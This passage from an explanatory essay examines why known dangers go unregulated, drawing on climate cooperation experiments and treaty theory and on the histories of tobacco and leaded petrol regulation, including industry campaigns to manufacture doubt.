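| 140 to 160 | 0 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | 0 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | 0; one group cut its risk by 7% | 18% |

Groups given the range 145 to 155 behaved very differently from groups given 140 to 160. The two ranges look much alike, but they fall on opposite sides of the predicted line. Trust changed as well. Players mostly used pledges to tell the others what they intended to give when the range was narrow, and to encourage the others to give when it was wide. A gap between what governments promise and what they do may therefore result from their incentives, and not simply from bad faith.

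Players were slightly less selfish than the theory assumes. It predicts that they will buy no chips beyond the line, but most bought some, usually the cheap ones. The game also lasted only one round and the players knew the exact odds, while governments deal with each other for decades and nobody can give them exact odds for the climate.

In *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025) made the game more realistic by letting the evidence improve during play. They used Milinski's ten rounds and groups of six, with 240 participants in Australia. Some groups knew that the threshold was $120, while the others knew only that it lay between $0 and $240. After five rounds, some of the uncertain groups received an unexpected warning that narrowed the range to either $84–156 or $108–132. A group that missed the threshold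 lost 90% of its remaining money.

On average, groups that knew the threshold had a 90% chance of avoiding the loss, while groups that never got a warning had a 42% chance. The chance was 38% with the vaguer warning, which did not help, and rose to 61% with the precise one. Groups that got the precise warning then contributed significantly more than groups without one, but the rise in the chance of success was not statistically significant, with only ten groups in each condition.

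Part of the difference between the 42% and the near-total failures in Magdeburg comes from the ranges used in the games. Groups without a warning gave about $101 on average, which is 42% of $240. Their range began at zero, so every dollar reduced the risk, whereas in the Magdeburg game with a range of 100 to 200, the first 100 chips did not reduce it at all.

Even with a precise warning, only two groups in ten raised $132, the highest possible threshold. That amount would have made a group safe and required $22 from each member. Most groups aimed for about $120, the middle of the range, which left an even chance of losing. An early warning that locates a danger fairly well may therefore lead people to act but not to do enough to be safe.

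### Treaties that enforce themselves

Unlike players in a laboratory, states have no authority above them to enforce the rules. Scott Barrett therefore argued in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994) that a treaty must be self-enforcing, meaning that no member would gain by leaving and no outsider would gain by joining. The treaty can also include only punishments that members would want to carry out when the time came.

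The ten-state game without a threshold shows how demanding this is. Suppose that treaty members act whenever doing so benefits them as a group. A treaty of three would then hold. Each member would receive 15 from the three acts at a cost of 10, for a net gain of 5. If one left, the other two would each receive 10 at a cost of 10, so they would have no reason to keep acting, and the state that left would lose its net gain.

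Suppose ten states face a shared danger, and each state that acts pays 10 and gives every state, including itself, a benefit of 5. If four states sign a treaty to act, each ends up 10 better off, but a state that left would still receive 15 from the other three and pay nothing, so the treaty does not hold. A treaty of three can hold, because if one member left, the other two would gain nothing by continuing to act. The other seven states stay outside and do not act.

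Even if all ten states sign a treaty and threaten that everyone will stop if anyone leaves, a state thinking of leaving can reasonably doubt the threat, because the other nine would each lose 35 by stopping. The state would gain 5 by leaving if the others carried on, though it would lose far more if they stopped. Barrett found more generally that when cooperation would bring large gains over what states do separately, a self-enforcing treaty can usually hold only a few members, and that when many states join, the treaty tends to achieve little.

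People may be more willing to punish than this reasoning implies. In a public-goods experiment by Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter (2000), players could pay to reduce one another's earnings. When group members stayed the same, contributions rose almost to the maximum with punishment and fell towards zero without it. But those players could see exactly what each other player had given, and they could punish one person without harming the rest. A government that stops protecting the climate to punish a neighbour harms everybody, including its own citizens.

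Barrett's *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes* provides the theory behind the Magdeburg experiments. If states know where the threshold is, and the loss from crossing it is large compared with the cost of avoiding it, fear of the catastrophe is enough to make them cooperate, and a treaty only has to coordinate them.

When the threshold is too uncertain to act as a penalty, negotiators have to provide one themselves. In the ten-member treaty, any penalty above 5 would be enough if the members were willing to impose it. Barrett and Dannenberg, as well as Hurlstone and colleagues, cite the trade restrictions in the ozone treaty as a penalty that worked.

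### Free riding or distributive conflict?

The explanations so far treat each state as a single player with a single set of costs and benefits. Michaël Aklin and Matto Mildenberger think this is the wrong place to start. In *Prisoners of the Wrong Dilemma* (2020), they argue that the evidence for free riding in climate politics is weak for such an influential theory. If fear of free riders held governments back, they reason, governments would match their policies to what others did, and would do little until a treaty restrained the free riders. Instead, governments have adopted climate policies regardless of what other countries were doing, both with and without such a treaty. Aklin and Mildenberger attribute this to conflict within each country over who gains and who loses from climate policy.

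Olson's reasoning about concentrated interests fits this account well. Suppose an act costs a state 10 and benefits its own citizens by 12. The state should act even if no other state does. But if the whole cost falls on one industry and the benefit is spread over millions of people, the industry may well block the act. An outsider who saw the government fail to contribute to a public good might conclude that it was free riding.

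Kennard and Schnakenberg (2023) replied in *Comment* that Aklin and Mildenberger had tested the wrong predictions. Standard models of collective action, they argue, do not imply that states will match one another's policies, or that they will do nothing without a formal agreement. The ten-state game supports both points. A state has no reason to match the others, because acting leaves it 5 worse off however many act. And if one state were so exposed to the danger that each act was worth 12 to it, it would act alone and without a treaty while the other nine rode free. Free riding among unequal states would therefore produce roughly the uneven, unilateral record that Aklin and Mildenberger describe.

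Aklin and Mildenberger (2023) replied in the same issue of the journal with *The Persistent Absence of Empirical Evidence for Free-Riding in Global Climate Politics* and, as the title indicates, kept their position. Kennard and Schnakenberg seem to be right about the logic, so the climate record does not refute free riding. But if the theory is compatible with the record whether or not governments act, the record does not support it either. Aklin and Mildenberger had warned in 2020 that the two accounts often predict the same behaviour.

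Thomas Hale argues in *Catalytic cooperation* (2018) that the chief obstacle to cutting emissions is often governments' lack of a reason to start, rather than their fear of free riders. Some climate measures bring private benefits along with the public one, countries differ in how much they want to act, and each step can make the next one cheaper, as when a growing market lowers the price of a technology. Under those conditions, a few early movers can change what others find worthwhile. In the ten-state game, by contrast, one state's action never makes another's cheaper.

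What politicians say is poor evidence for distinguishing free riding from distributive conflict, because a minister protecting a domestic industry has a strong incentive to blame foreigners. Opponents of AI rules in the United States can likewise invoke China whether or not Chinese policy is their real concern.

Comparing countries' pledges is not much better. *Does the World Free Ride on US Pledges* proposes a "climate reciprocity ratio", which is the emission cuts the rest of the world has pledged divided by those the United States has pledged. A high ratio would count against the simple picture in which one country cuts emissions while the others do nothing. But it would not show that the others made their pledges because of the American one, since falling technology prices could have led all of them to pledge more.

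In *Conditional Cooperation and Climate Change*, Dustin Tingley and Michael Tomz (2014) used surveys to study public opinion in the United States and 25 other countries. They found little support for cutting fossil fuel use only if other countries did the same, which is evidence against the idea that fear of being exploited drives public opinion. They also found considerable support for economic sanctions against polluting countries, so people seem to care whether others contribute. However, governments negotiate treaties, and they may be more calculating than voters.

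A better test is whether countries adopt measures that would benefit them even if no other country acted. Free riding cannot explain a failure to adopt these, but distributive conflict can. Burning less coal, for instance, reduces local air pollution as well as warming. *How Much Carbon Pricing is in Countries' Own Interests?* (Ian Parry, Chandara Veung and Dirk Heine, 2014) estimated that the twenty largest emitters would have gained from an average carbon price of about $57 per tonne in 2010, before counting any benefit to the climate. Few of them charged close to that. If the estimate is even roughly right, a good part of the inaction has domestic causes. But free riding could still hinder cuts that go well beyond a country's own interest, so the balance between the two problems may change as countries do more.

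The best evidence on whether distributive conflict or free riding blocks a climate law would come from cases where only one of the two conditions changes. If a government compensated the regions and industries that stood to lose, and the law then passed even though other countries had not changed what they were doing, distributive conflict was probably the obstacle. If compensation achieved nothing, but the law passed once other states credibly committed to act, free riding would be the better explanation. A threat of tariffs against countries that hold back would be harder to interpret because it affects both conditions. It punishes free riding, but it also changes the domestic conflict by giving the threatened country's exporters a reason to support a climate law at home.

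## Why did proof that smoking kills take decades to become law?

A country that reduces smoking gets nearly all of the health benefit itself, so fear that other countries would free-ride explains very little of the delay in regulating tobacco. Most of the causes lie inside each country. The American record is especially useful because lawsuits there forced the cigarette companies to hand over their internal documents.

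### The evidence by 1954

In England and Wales, recorded deaths from lung cancer rose from 612 in 1922 to 9,287 in 1947. Some doctors attributed the rise to better diagnosis, while others suspected car exhaust or newly tarred roads. *Smoking and Carcinoma of the Lung* (Doll and Hill, 1950) compared 709 lung cancer patients from twenty London hospitals with 709 patients of the same sex and similar age who had other diseases. Only 2 of the 649 men with lung cancer were non-smokers, compared with 27 of the 649 men in the comparison group. The risk seemed to rise roughly in proportion to the number of cigarettes smoked.

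The interviewers might have questioned the cancer patients more closely than the others. To check, Doll and Hill looked at 209 patients whom the interviewers had wrongly believed to have lung cancer. These patients' smoking habits resembled those of the other patients without the disease, so biased interviewing could not explain the result. Cancer could not have caused the smoking either, because the smoking always came first. However, it made no difference whether patients said they inhaled, which was awkward for the claim that smoking caused the disease.

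Ernst Wynder and Evarts Graham had published a similar American study four months earlier. Of their 605 men with lung cancer, 1.3% were non-smokers, compared with 14.6% of other hospital patients of the same ages. Thun reports in *When truth is unwelcome* that, by modern methods, the British figures imply that cigarette smokers had about 14 times the risk of people who had never smoked, and the American figures nearly 7 times. Many doctors were unconvinced, and most of them smoked. Graham, a heavy smoker, gave up in 1951 and died of lung cancer six years later.

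Both studies relied on what sick people remembered, so researchers next recorded people's smoking habits and then tracked who died. *Mortality from cancer in relation to smoking* (Doll, Peto and colleagues, 2005) describes the longest of these studies, which followed 34,439 male British doctors from 1951 to 2001. Proctor's *The history of the discovery of the cigarette–lung cancer link* reports that by 1954 the study had already shown that smoking 35 or more cigarettes a day multiplied the odds of dying from lung cancer by 40. In the United States, 22,000 volunteers collected data on 187,766 men. The Center for the Study of Tobacco and Society's *Covering Cancer?* reports that the regular cigarette smokers among these men had a death rate 63% higher than those who had never smoked. Meanwhile, Wynder and Graham had painted cigarette tar on mice, and about half of the animals developed tumours.

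Proctor, a historian, thinks the scientific case was closed by the end of the 1950s. In a 1959 review, leading public health scientists came close to saying so. They wrote that the findings would generally have been accepted as beyond dispute if they had been about a new product, without hundreds of millions of addicted users or a large industry behind it.

### How the companies answered

Life magazine covered the mouse experiment at length, and cigarette companies' share prices fell sharply. On 14 December 1953 the heads of the largest American manufacturers, except Liggett, met at the Plaza Hotel in Manhattan to plan a joint response. Three weeks later they published the Tobacco Industry Research Committee (TIRC)'s *A Frank Statement To Cigarette Smokers* (1954) as a full-page advertisement in more than 400 newspapers. Associations of tobacco growers and warehouse owners also signed it.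 The advertisement said that lung cancer had many possible causes, that there was no proof smoking was one of them, and that the statistics could equally well implicate other aspects of modern life. It also promised to fund research through TIRC, which was new. According to Tobacco Tactics' *Tobacco Industry Research Committee*, the public relations firm Hill & Knowlton ran the committee from one floor below its own offices.

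Paying for research made the companies look responsible and gave them a reason to ask everyone else to wait. Much of the research had little to do with cigarettes. In a 1989 survey of scientists funded by the committee's successor, only one in six said their work concerned the link between smoking and health. The committee's scientific head, Clarence Cook Little, held that statistics could not prove a cause and that biologists first had to work out how cancer develops. Some independent scientists also wanted a known mechanism or a randomised trial, so the companies could draw on an existing scientific dispute. But nobody could randomly assign people to smoke for thirty years, so anyone who insisted on such a trial could keep waiting indefinitely.

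The tobacco companies' own researchers were privately reaching the conclusion that the companies disputed. Proctor cites a 1953 survey by Claude Teague, a chemist at R. J. Reynolds, which found that clinical data were confirming the link between smoking and cancer. That summer the American Tobacco Company paid for secret animal tests to see whether the tobacco or the cigarette paper was causing cancer, and the results pointed to the tobacco. In a 1972 memo, Fred Panzer, a vice president of the Tobacco Institute, the industry's lobby group, wrote that the industry's strategy for nearly twenty years had included "creating doubt about the health charge without actually denying it".

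The Tobacco Institute hired researchers to question audiences before and after a 1972 film on smoking and health. The share who agreed that smoking causes lung cancer fell from 74.9% to 57.1%, though the comparison doesn't show how long the change lasted. Surveys of the wider public suggest that the companies' main argument had spread. The U.S. Surgeon General's *The Health Consequences of Smoking* (2014) reports that in 1966 more than 60% of smokers agreed that the link to cancer was "not yet proved" because it was "only based on statistics".

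The historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway describe these methods as a playbook that other industries later adopted, according to *Social Studies of Science and denialism*. Oil companies, which had made their own projections of global warming, are a prominent example. Other industries had also used the methods before tobacco companies did. Makers of leaded petrol had controlled much of the research on lead, and the American sugar industry had set up a foundation in 1943 to fund favourable studies. *Sugar Industry Influence on the Scientific Agenda* reports that the tobacco committee hired that foundation's first scientific director in 1954.

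### What each response changed

Surgeon General Luther Terry, the chief public health spokesman of the US government, appointed ten experts to review the evidence for the 1964 report on smoking. He excluded anyone who had taken a public position on smoking, and he let medical bodies, government agencies and the Tobacco Institute strike names from the list of candidates. The committee did no new research. It had 25 case-control studies, which compare sick people with others as Doll and Hill did, and seven studies that followed people over time. In those seven, smokers died of lung cancer at 10.8 times the rate of non-smokers, according to *Two Surgeon General's reports on smoking and cancer*. The historian Allan Brandt calls this approach "procedural science", because much of the report's authority came from how the committee worked.

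Surgeon General Luther Terry's 1964 report settled for the federal government whether smoking causes disease, but it recommended only "appropriate remedial action". Terry had planned a second stage to decide what that action should be, but it never fully took place. Health officials therefore had the country's attention but no detailed proposal of their own.

In 1965, Congress passed a law requiring every cigarette pack to carry the words "Caution: Cigarette Smoking May Be Hazardous to Your Health", a much weaker statement than the committee's conclusion. In return for accepting the label, the industry got protection from stronger rules. The law barred the Federal Trade Commission, which polices misleading advertising, from taking new action on cigarette advertising for four years. It also barred states from requiring any other health warning on packs. A second law, in 1970, stopped states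 from restricting cigarette advertising on health grounds. Companies also used the label in court to argue that smokers had always known the risks, while still disputing those risks in public.

**The broadcast advertising ban.** In 1967 a lawyer, John Banzhaf, persuaded the federal broadcasting regulator to make stations that carried cigarette advertisements give free airtime to anti-smoking messages. The three main networks broadcast 1,300 of these messages in 1968. Annual consumption fell from 4,197 cigarettes per adult in 1966 to 3,969 in 1970. Congress then banned cigarette advertising on radio and television from 1971. The ban also ended the stations' duty to carry the anti-smoking messages, one of the few measures that seemed to be working, and consumption rose again for a time. The companies moved their advertising elsewhere, raising their spending in magazines from $62 million in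 1970 to $152 million in 1976. A sample of major magazines cut their coverage of smoking and health by 65% in the years after the ban.

**Second-hand smoke and local bans.** Arizona restricted smoking in some public places in 1973, and Berkeley, California, limited it in restaurants in 1977, before there was good evidence that other people's smoke caused cancer. The first major studies linking second-hand smoke to lung cancer appeared in 1981, and the Surgeon General declared it a cause of the disease only in 1986. But many non-smokers already disliked the smoke, and people saw even a small risk differently when it fell on those who had not chosen it. Local action spread quickly once the evidence arrived, and the number of communities with smoking restrictions almost quadrupled between 1985 and 1988, to more than 300. The tobacco companies fought this evidence too. Philip Morris's "sand in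 the gears" strategy delayed a federal assessment of second-hand smoke by two and a half years, according to Landman and Glantz (2009).

Smokers who sued tobacco companies had to answer the argument that they had chosen to smoke. That argument did not apply to the states that sued in the 1990s to recover what they had spent on treating smokers. In 1998, 46 states settled with the four largest companies for $206 billion over 25 years, according to *Public versus internal conceptions of addiction*. The settlement also closed the Tobacco Institute and the successor to the industry's research committee.

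The lawsuits may have mattered as much for the evidence they produced as for the money. Courts can compel a company to hand over documents that scientists and journalists cannot demand. *Why addressing conflicts of interest is essential to progress* describes a 1989 planning document written for a large British tobacco company. The document shows that companies knew their voluntary agreements on labelling and marketing did not work, and promoted them partly to prevent binding rules. But researchers did not publish the first study based on internal documents until 1995, more than forty years after the Plaza meeting.

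The Family Smoking Prevention and Tobacco Control Act of 2009 gave the FDA power over the contents and marketing of cigarettes. In the mid-1960s, federal health officials had rejected that idea as impractical. The FDA still cannot ban cigarettes or require companies to remove all the nicotine. The act also gave states back some power to restrict where and when companies advertise. Philip Morris, the market leader, supported it.

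The US government's National Health Interview Survey gives smoking rates at or near each stage:

| Year | Stage | Adults who smoked |
|---|---|---|
| 1965 | Labelling law | 42% |
| 1974 | Three years after the broadcast ban | 37% |
| 1985 | Year before the report on second-hand smoke | 30% |
| 1998 | State settlement | 24% |
| 2009 | FDA law | 21% |
| 2022 | | 12% |

The decline is too steady to credit to any one law. Taxes, smoking bans and changing social norms overlapped, and each made the others easier. In Britain, smoking among men also fell, from 80% in 1950 to less than 30% by 2005 (Kinlen, 2005, *Sir Richard Doll, epidemiologist*). About 1.3 billion people worldwide still use tobacco, according to the Center for the Study of Tobacco and Society's *Blowing Smoke*.

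### Did the tobacco convention reduce smoking?

In 1970, the WHO's member states, meeting as the World Health Assembly, called on governments to reduce smoking. A WHO committee set out suitable policies in 1979 (Puska and Daube, 2018, *Impact assessment of the WHO Framework Convention on Tobacco Control*), but governments began negotiating a treaty only in 1999. They adopted the Framework Convention on Tobacco Control in 2003, and by 2019 it bound 181 parties. The United States signed but did not ratify it. The convention promotes measures such as higher taxes, smoke-free places and advertising bans, but it has no means of enforcement.

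Hoffman, Poirier and colleagues (2019) tested the treaty's effect in *Impact of the WHO Framework Convention on Tobacco Control*, using data from 71 countries that accounted for over 95% of the world's cigarette consumption. They checked whether the yearly change in cigarettes per adult departed from its earlier trend after 2003. They also used each country's economy, politics, tobacco industry and level of development to predict how much its people would have smoked without the treaty. Neither method showed that world consumption had fallen faster. The result was the same when they counted from the start of negotiations or from the year the treaty took effect in each country.

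The world figure combined opposite trends in richer and poorer countries. By 2013 the average adult in high-income countries was smoking over 1,000 fewer cigarettes a year than predicted, while the average adult in low- and middle-income countries was smoking over 500 more. Hoffman and colleagues suggest that companies may have responded to strict rules in rich countries by shifting their marketing to poorer ones. If so, the convention may have helped move the harm there. But rising incomes also made cigarettes more affordable in those countries, and the study cannot separate the two explanations.

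Hoffman and colleagues accept that the recommended policies work where governments carry them out fully. They argue only that adopting a treaty did not make enough governments do so. Paraje, Flores Muñoz and colleagues (2024), however, credit ratification with reducing smoking. In *Reductions in smoking due to ratification of the Framework Convention*, they studied smoking among people under 25, and quitting among those aged 45 to 59, in 170 countries over the ten years after ratification.

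The studies may disagree because Paraje and colleagues looked at the ages when people usually start or quit smoking. Total cigarette sales change more slowly, since most established smokers carry on, and Hoffman and colleagues concede that ten years may have been too short. Paraje and colleagues also left out China, but that is a less likely explanation because the 2019 result held without China too. Both studies are weakened by having to compare the world with a projection of its own past, because almost every country joined the convention. The treaty may well have helped some governments to act, but the evidence that it changed how much the world smokes is weak.

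### How much of the delay was due to denial?

Doctors' smoking habits provide some evidence that the tobacco companies' campaign mattered. The share of American doctors who smoked fell from 60% in 1949 to 30% in 1964, while national cigarette consumption per adult rose in most years. Nicotine is just as addictive for doctors, so addiction alone cannot explain why the public was slower to quit. However, doctors also saw patients die of lung cancer, which may have given them more reason to quit. Even among doctors, only a third agreed in 1960 that smoking was a major cause of the disease.

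Smokers had their own reasons to welcome the tobacco companies' arguments for doubt. In a 1956 study, better-educated non-smokers were more likely than other non-smokers to accept that science had proved a link between smoking and ill health, but among smokers the better educated were less likely to accept it.

Denial also supported the view that smoking was a private choice. Before Terry's committee began work, the health secretary, Anthony Celebrezze, had said that the federal government should not tell citizens to stop smoking. Most early measures therefore did little more than inform people. The 1964 report called smoking a habit rather than an addiction, and the Surgeon General did not reverse that judgement until 1988. An internal Tobacco Institute memo warned that companies could not defend smoking as a free choice if the smoker was addicted.

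Other obstacles did not depend on doubt about the science. The American Medical Association opposed mandatory warning labels in 1964, which historians attribute partly to its need for allies from tobacco-growing states in its fight against public health insurance in Congress. *Inhaling Democracy* describes how cigarette firms in West Germany had won a place in post-war economic and trade policy. Tax revenue gave finance ministries a reason to protect sales, but this explains less than it seems to, because a higher tax can reduce smoking and still raise more money. The 1998 settlement created a similar conflict of interest for American states, because the payments they receive shrink when cigarette sales fall.

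Denial probably delayed the law most before 1964, while officials could still say that experts disagreed. It explains much less of the later delay. In the 1970s, about 70% of Americans accepted that smoking causes lung cancer, yet Congress did not give the FDA authority over cigarettes until 2009. By then the dispute had long been about who would bear the cost of regulation and whether the government should interfere at all.

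## Why did lead stay in petrol after it was known to poison people?

Unlike cigarettes, leaded petrol was involved in a sudden and frightening accident less than two years after it went on sale. The accident led to a pause in sales and an official inquiry, but the shock was not enough to bring about a rule removing lead from petrol, and American motorists burned leaded petrol for another seventy years.

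In December 1921, researchers at General Motors (GM) in Dayton, Ohio, found that adding a few grams of tetraethyl lead to each gallon of petrol stopped engines from "knocking", which happens when fuel ignites at the wrong moment and limits an engine's power. Treating a gallon cost a penny. Physicians had known for centuries that lead was a poison, and several scientists wrote to warn GM. *ETHYL* (Kovarik, 2005) recounts that the Public Health Service also asked whether the fuel might be a serious menace to health. Thomas Midgley, who led the research, replied in December 1922 that GM had considered the problem very seriously but had no experimental data. Two months later the fuel was on sale, and Midgley was estimating that it could earn about $36 million a year.

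### The Bayway deaths

In the last week of October 1924, workers making tetraethyl lead at Standard Oil's Bayway refinery in New Jersey began to convulse and hallucinate. *A 'Gift of God'?* (Rosner and Markowitz, 1985) reports that five of the 49 men in the plant died and 35 others fell seriously ill. Reporters soon learned of earlier deaths at GM's site in Dayton and at a DuPont plant in Deepwater, New Jersey. Workers called the Deepwater plant "the House of the Butterflies" because poisoned men snatched at imaginary insects. A Bayway supervisor suggested that overwork had driven the men insane. Midgley washed his hands in tetraethyl lead in front of journalists to show that it was safe, although he had recently taken a long holiday in Florida to recover from lead poisoning.

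New York City, Philadelphia, New Jersey and other places banned leaded petrol, and New York's ban lasted more than three years. The day after the fifth death, the federal Bureau of Mines published animal tests that found that exhaust fumes posed little danger to the public. GM had helped pay for the tests. The Ethyl Corporation, which GM and its partners had set up to sell the fuel, had a contractual right to approve the results before publication. Alice Hamilton of Harvard, a leading authority on industrial poisons, objected that the bureau had kept the cages well ventilated and had not let lead dust build up.

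Bayway met nearly every condition for a focusing event, but it gave no direct evidence of the danger to the public. The workers had handled concentrated tetraethyl lead, while motorists would buy it heavily diluted and everyone else would breathe small amounts of lead dust for years. *The Use of Tetraethyl Lead Gasoline in Its Relation to Public Health* (Howell, Chesley and colleagues, 1926), a later expert review for the government, said that the accidents "threw no direct light" on the danger from selling the fuel to the public. The companies could therefore make the factories safer and keep selling the fuel.

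### The 1925 conference

The Ethyl Corporation stopped selling leaded petrol on 5 May 1925. On 20 May, Surgeon General Hugh Cumming brought more than 100 representatives of industry, labour and public health to a conference in Washington. He told them that no federal law would let him control shipments of tetraethyl lead, even if they found it harmful. Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, said the government would have had full authority if petrol were a food. He urged the conference to ask Congress for similar power over other substances, but its final resolution did not make that request.

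Frank Howard, speaking for the companies, called tetraethyl lead an "apparent gift of God" that would save petroleum. Grace Burnham of the Workers' Health Bureau answered that it had been no gift of God to the men it killed. Henderson and Hamilton wanted the companies to prove the fuel safe before selling it. Rosner and Markowitz found that most of the public health officials disagreed and thought a ban would need overwhelming evidence of actual harm. Henry Vaughan, president of the American Public Health Association, said nothing in the statistics of large cities would justify a ban.

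The companies also claimed that only lead could prevent knocking, but Kovarik found plenty of evidence in their own files that they knew of alternatives. Blending petrol with 10 to 20 per cent alcohol had the same effect, and Midgley had privately called alcohol "the fuel of the future". Standard Oil's blend of petrol and benzene was so well established around Baltimore and Washington that the company could not replace it with leaded petrol. Benzene is itself poisonous, as Howard pointed out at the conference, so not every substitute was an improvement. The files don't establish how much it would have cost to supply the whole country with alcohol blends, but they do show that the companies misled the conference about whether alternatives existed.

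According to the New York World, the organisers had allowed four or five days and had meant to hear from people with rival additives. They dropped that subject and finished in one day. Henderson, one of the critics, contributed to the early finish by asking to end that evening because he and his colleagues had come at their own expense. Two New York health experts then proposed keeping leaded petrol off the market until a committee had reported. Howard strongly objected to the conference doing this, and the final resolution only endorsed the company's decision to suspend sales temporarily.

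Cumming's committee of seven took about seven months and examined 252 men in Dayton and Cincinnati, including 77 who drove cars on leaded petrol and 57 who worked in garages or filling stations that handled it. None had used the fuel for much more than two years. The committee found some damaged red blood cells but no obvious cases of poisoning, and concluded that there were "no good grounds" for a ban if proper regulations controlled the fuel's use.

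Nobody had properly measured how much lead people would breathe in the street. Henderson calculated that a person in heavy traffic might inhale half a milligram in ten hours, or more than 100 micrograms per cubic metre of air, assuming that all the lead left the exhaust. Reid Hunt, a member of the committee, gave an estimate he called very tentative, of 0.02 micrograms per cubic metre. He relied on an Ethyl laboratory test in which most of the lead was not found in the exhaust and was assumed to have stayed in the engine. The two estimates differed by a factor of about 5,000. By the 1960s, city air contained more than 1 microgram per cubic metre, so Hunt's figure was far too low as a forecast and Henderson's was probably too high.

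Howell and colleagues admitted that they had studied few people for a short time. They warned that wider use might create new dangers and that even slight storage of lead in the body might eventually cause chronic disease. They said the investigation "must not be allowed to lapse" and asked for money from Congress to continue it. Sales resumed in June 1926, and the government left the research to the industry.

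### The Kehoe rule

That research fell to Robert Kehoe, a physician whom GM had hired in 1924 to study the hazards in its plants. He had told the conference that the companies would stop selling leaded petrol at once if anyone could show an actual danger to the public, but that nobody should discard such a useful material on the basis of opinions. The historian Alan Loeb calls this the Kehoe rule. Drawing on Loeb's work, Nriagu (1998), in *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe's Paradigm of "Show Me the Data"*, explains that the rule would vindicate the companies if the fuel was harmless, while leaving the public to bear any harm for as long as it took to prove.

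A supporter of leaded petrol made a reasonable case for the rule in 1975, arguing that nobody can be certain that a substance has no ill effects and that society would suffer if every product had to meet that standard. But waiting for proof of harm only works if somebody is free to look for it. The lead industry built Kehoe's laboratory at the University of Cincinnati and paid for most of his research and all of his salary except the dollar a year he got from the university. He was also the Ethyl Corporation's medical director. Kehoe wrote that his laboratory was the only source of new information on safe levels of lead for workers and the public.

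Kehoe held that lead was a natural part of the human body, that the body could get rid of it, and that it did no harm below a threshold. He set the threshold for adults at 80 micrograms per decilitre of blood, after experiments in which volunteers ate or breathed lead for months or years. The idea that lead was natural went back to tests he presented in 1925 on men from Columbus, Ohio, where nobody had sold leaded petrol. He found lead in the excreta of men with no known exposure. David Edsall of Harvard thought that Kehoe must have overlooked a source of lead or made a technical error. Edsall's colleague Joseph Aub had examined bones from 26 amputations and found no lead in ten of them. Kehoe nevertheless went on to treat the lead in apparently unexposed people as normal.

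Some researchers outside his laboratory did find harm. In 1943 Randolph Byers reported behavioural problems in 20 children who had suffered lead poisoning. According to Kovarik, lead industry officials offered Byers research money and threatened to sue when he refused it, and the work did not continue. Henderson had predicted the larger difficulty in April 1925. Lead poisoning, he said in a speech quoted in *Dynamic Geochemistry of Tetraethyl Lead Dust during the 20th Century*, would develop so gradually that nearly everyone would be using the fuel before the public and the government noticed. Between 1926 and 1985, Americans burned more than 6 million tons of lead in petrol.

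### Patterson and Needleman

Research on the age of the Earth began to undermine Kehoe's account. Clair Patterson, a geochemist at the California Institute of Technology, was measuring tiny amounts of lead in meteorites, but his samples kept picking up lead from the air, the water, people's clothes and his own hair. He developed strict methods to keep it out, and by using them he found that earlier researchers had mistaken modern contamination for the natural level of lead. Kehoe had looked for people unexposed to lead as a comparison group, but by Patterson's time there were none left.

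According to Caltech, most experts had believed that people took in roughly equal amounts of lead from natural and industrial sources. In September 1965 Patterson estimated that Americans carried up to 100 times as much lead as their preindustrial ancestors. He also estimated that city air contained about 2,000 times the natural level of lead, which he put at 0.0005 micrograms per cubic metre. Kehoe reviewed the paper before publication and called Patterson "woefully ignorant", but recommended publishing it so that others could demolish it. Both men testified before a Senate committee the following summer. Patterson lost research funding because of his stand, and oil industry figures on Caltech's board of visitors pressed his dean to dismiss him. His later work on Arctic ice and ocean sediments supported his conclusions.

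*Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe* (Needleman, 1998) treats the two scientists as representatives of the public health and industrial outlooks, but they also disagreed about facts. Patterson had shown that Kehoe's baseline was wrong, though a high level of lead is not necessarily harmful. He suspected that lead did damage below Kehoe's threshold but could not demonstrate it.

Herbert Needleman supplied much of the missing evidence. Blood tests mainly show recent exposure, but teeth keep a longer record, so he and his colleagues collected baby teeth from about 2,500 schoolchildren. Their 1979 study accounted for differences such as family background and found that children with more lead in their teeth did worse on every measure of school performance. These children had no obvious signs of poisoning. PBS's *The Man Who Warned the World About Lead* notes that researchers had thought of lead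 poisoning as a short-term problem that doctors could treat.

In 1982 a scientist working with the lead industry accused Needleman of manipulating his data. Advisers to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) eventually dismissed the charge. In 1991 Needleman faced a federal misconduct inquiry, which Kovarik traces to a suggestion from a law firm representing Ethyl. The inquiry upheld Needleman's methods and conclusions. By then other researchers had repeated his findings in several countries, so discrediting him would not have disproved them.

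### Why regulation finally moved

The first federal limits on lead in petrol date from 1973, before Needleman's study, and arose largely from concern about smog. Kovarik reports that air pollution disasters after the Second World War, in places such as Donora in Pennsylvania and London, revived public concern about the air. The Clean Air Act of 1970 required carmakers to cut carbon monoxide, nitrogen oxides and unburned fuel by 90%. GM's preferred solution was the catalytic converter, an exhaust device that uses platinum to break these pollutants down, but lead ruins the platinum. The air pollution disasters therefore helped to remove lead from petrol, although leaded petrol had not caused them.

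The converter also split the industries that had jointly defended lead in 1925. GM and Standard Oil sold their shares in Ethyl in 1962, by which time GM had been working on converters for at least four years. By the mid-1970s, Ethyl and DuPont still needed customers for lead, but GM needed petrol stations to sell unleaded fuel, so regulators no longer had to defeat the whole car industry.

The EPA had also proposed limits on health grounds in February 1972. It relied on evidence that lead interfered with the production of haem, the part of the blood that carries oxygen, especially at levels above 40 micrograms per decilitre. According to *A Personal Perspective on the Initial Federal Health-Based Regulation to Remove Lead*, few scientists would support the proposal in public, because it went against the accepted view and few studies had been published. The agency argued that the Clean Air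 Act did not require irrefutable evidence of harm.

In 1973 the EPA ordered refiners to reduce the average lead in a gallon from 2.2 grams to 1.7 grams in 1975 and 0.5 grams by 1979. Ethyl and DuPont sued. A three-judge panel ruled for the companies in late 1974, but the full appeals court reversed that in 1976. It ended the Kehoe rule in law for leaded petrol by holding that the relevant part of the Clean Air Act was precautionary, so the EPA could act without proving actual harm.

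Converters alone would have removed lead slowly, as people replaced their old cars. In 1985, ten years after the first cars with converters, leaded petrol still made up 40% of sales. By then the government had much better evidence. A national survey had found that average blood lead fell between 1976 and 1980 in step with the amount of lead in petrol. The EPA also published a cost-benefit analysis in 1985, and cut the limit from 1.1 to 0.5 grams of lead per gallon that July and to 0.1 grams the following January.

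| Period | Lead in US petrol | Average blood lead in US children under 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-1970s | 2.2 grams per gallon at the 1973 peak | 16.5 micrograms per decilitre |
| 1996 | Banned in fuel for road vehicles | 3.6 micrograms per decilitre |

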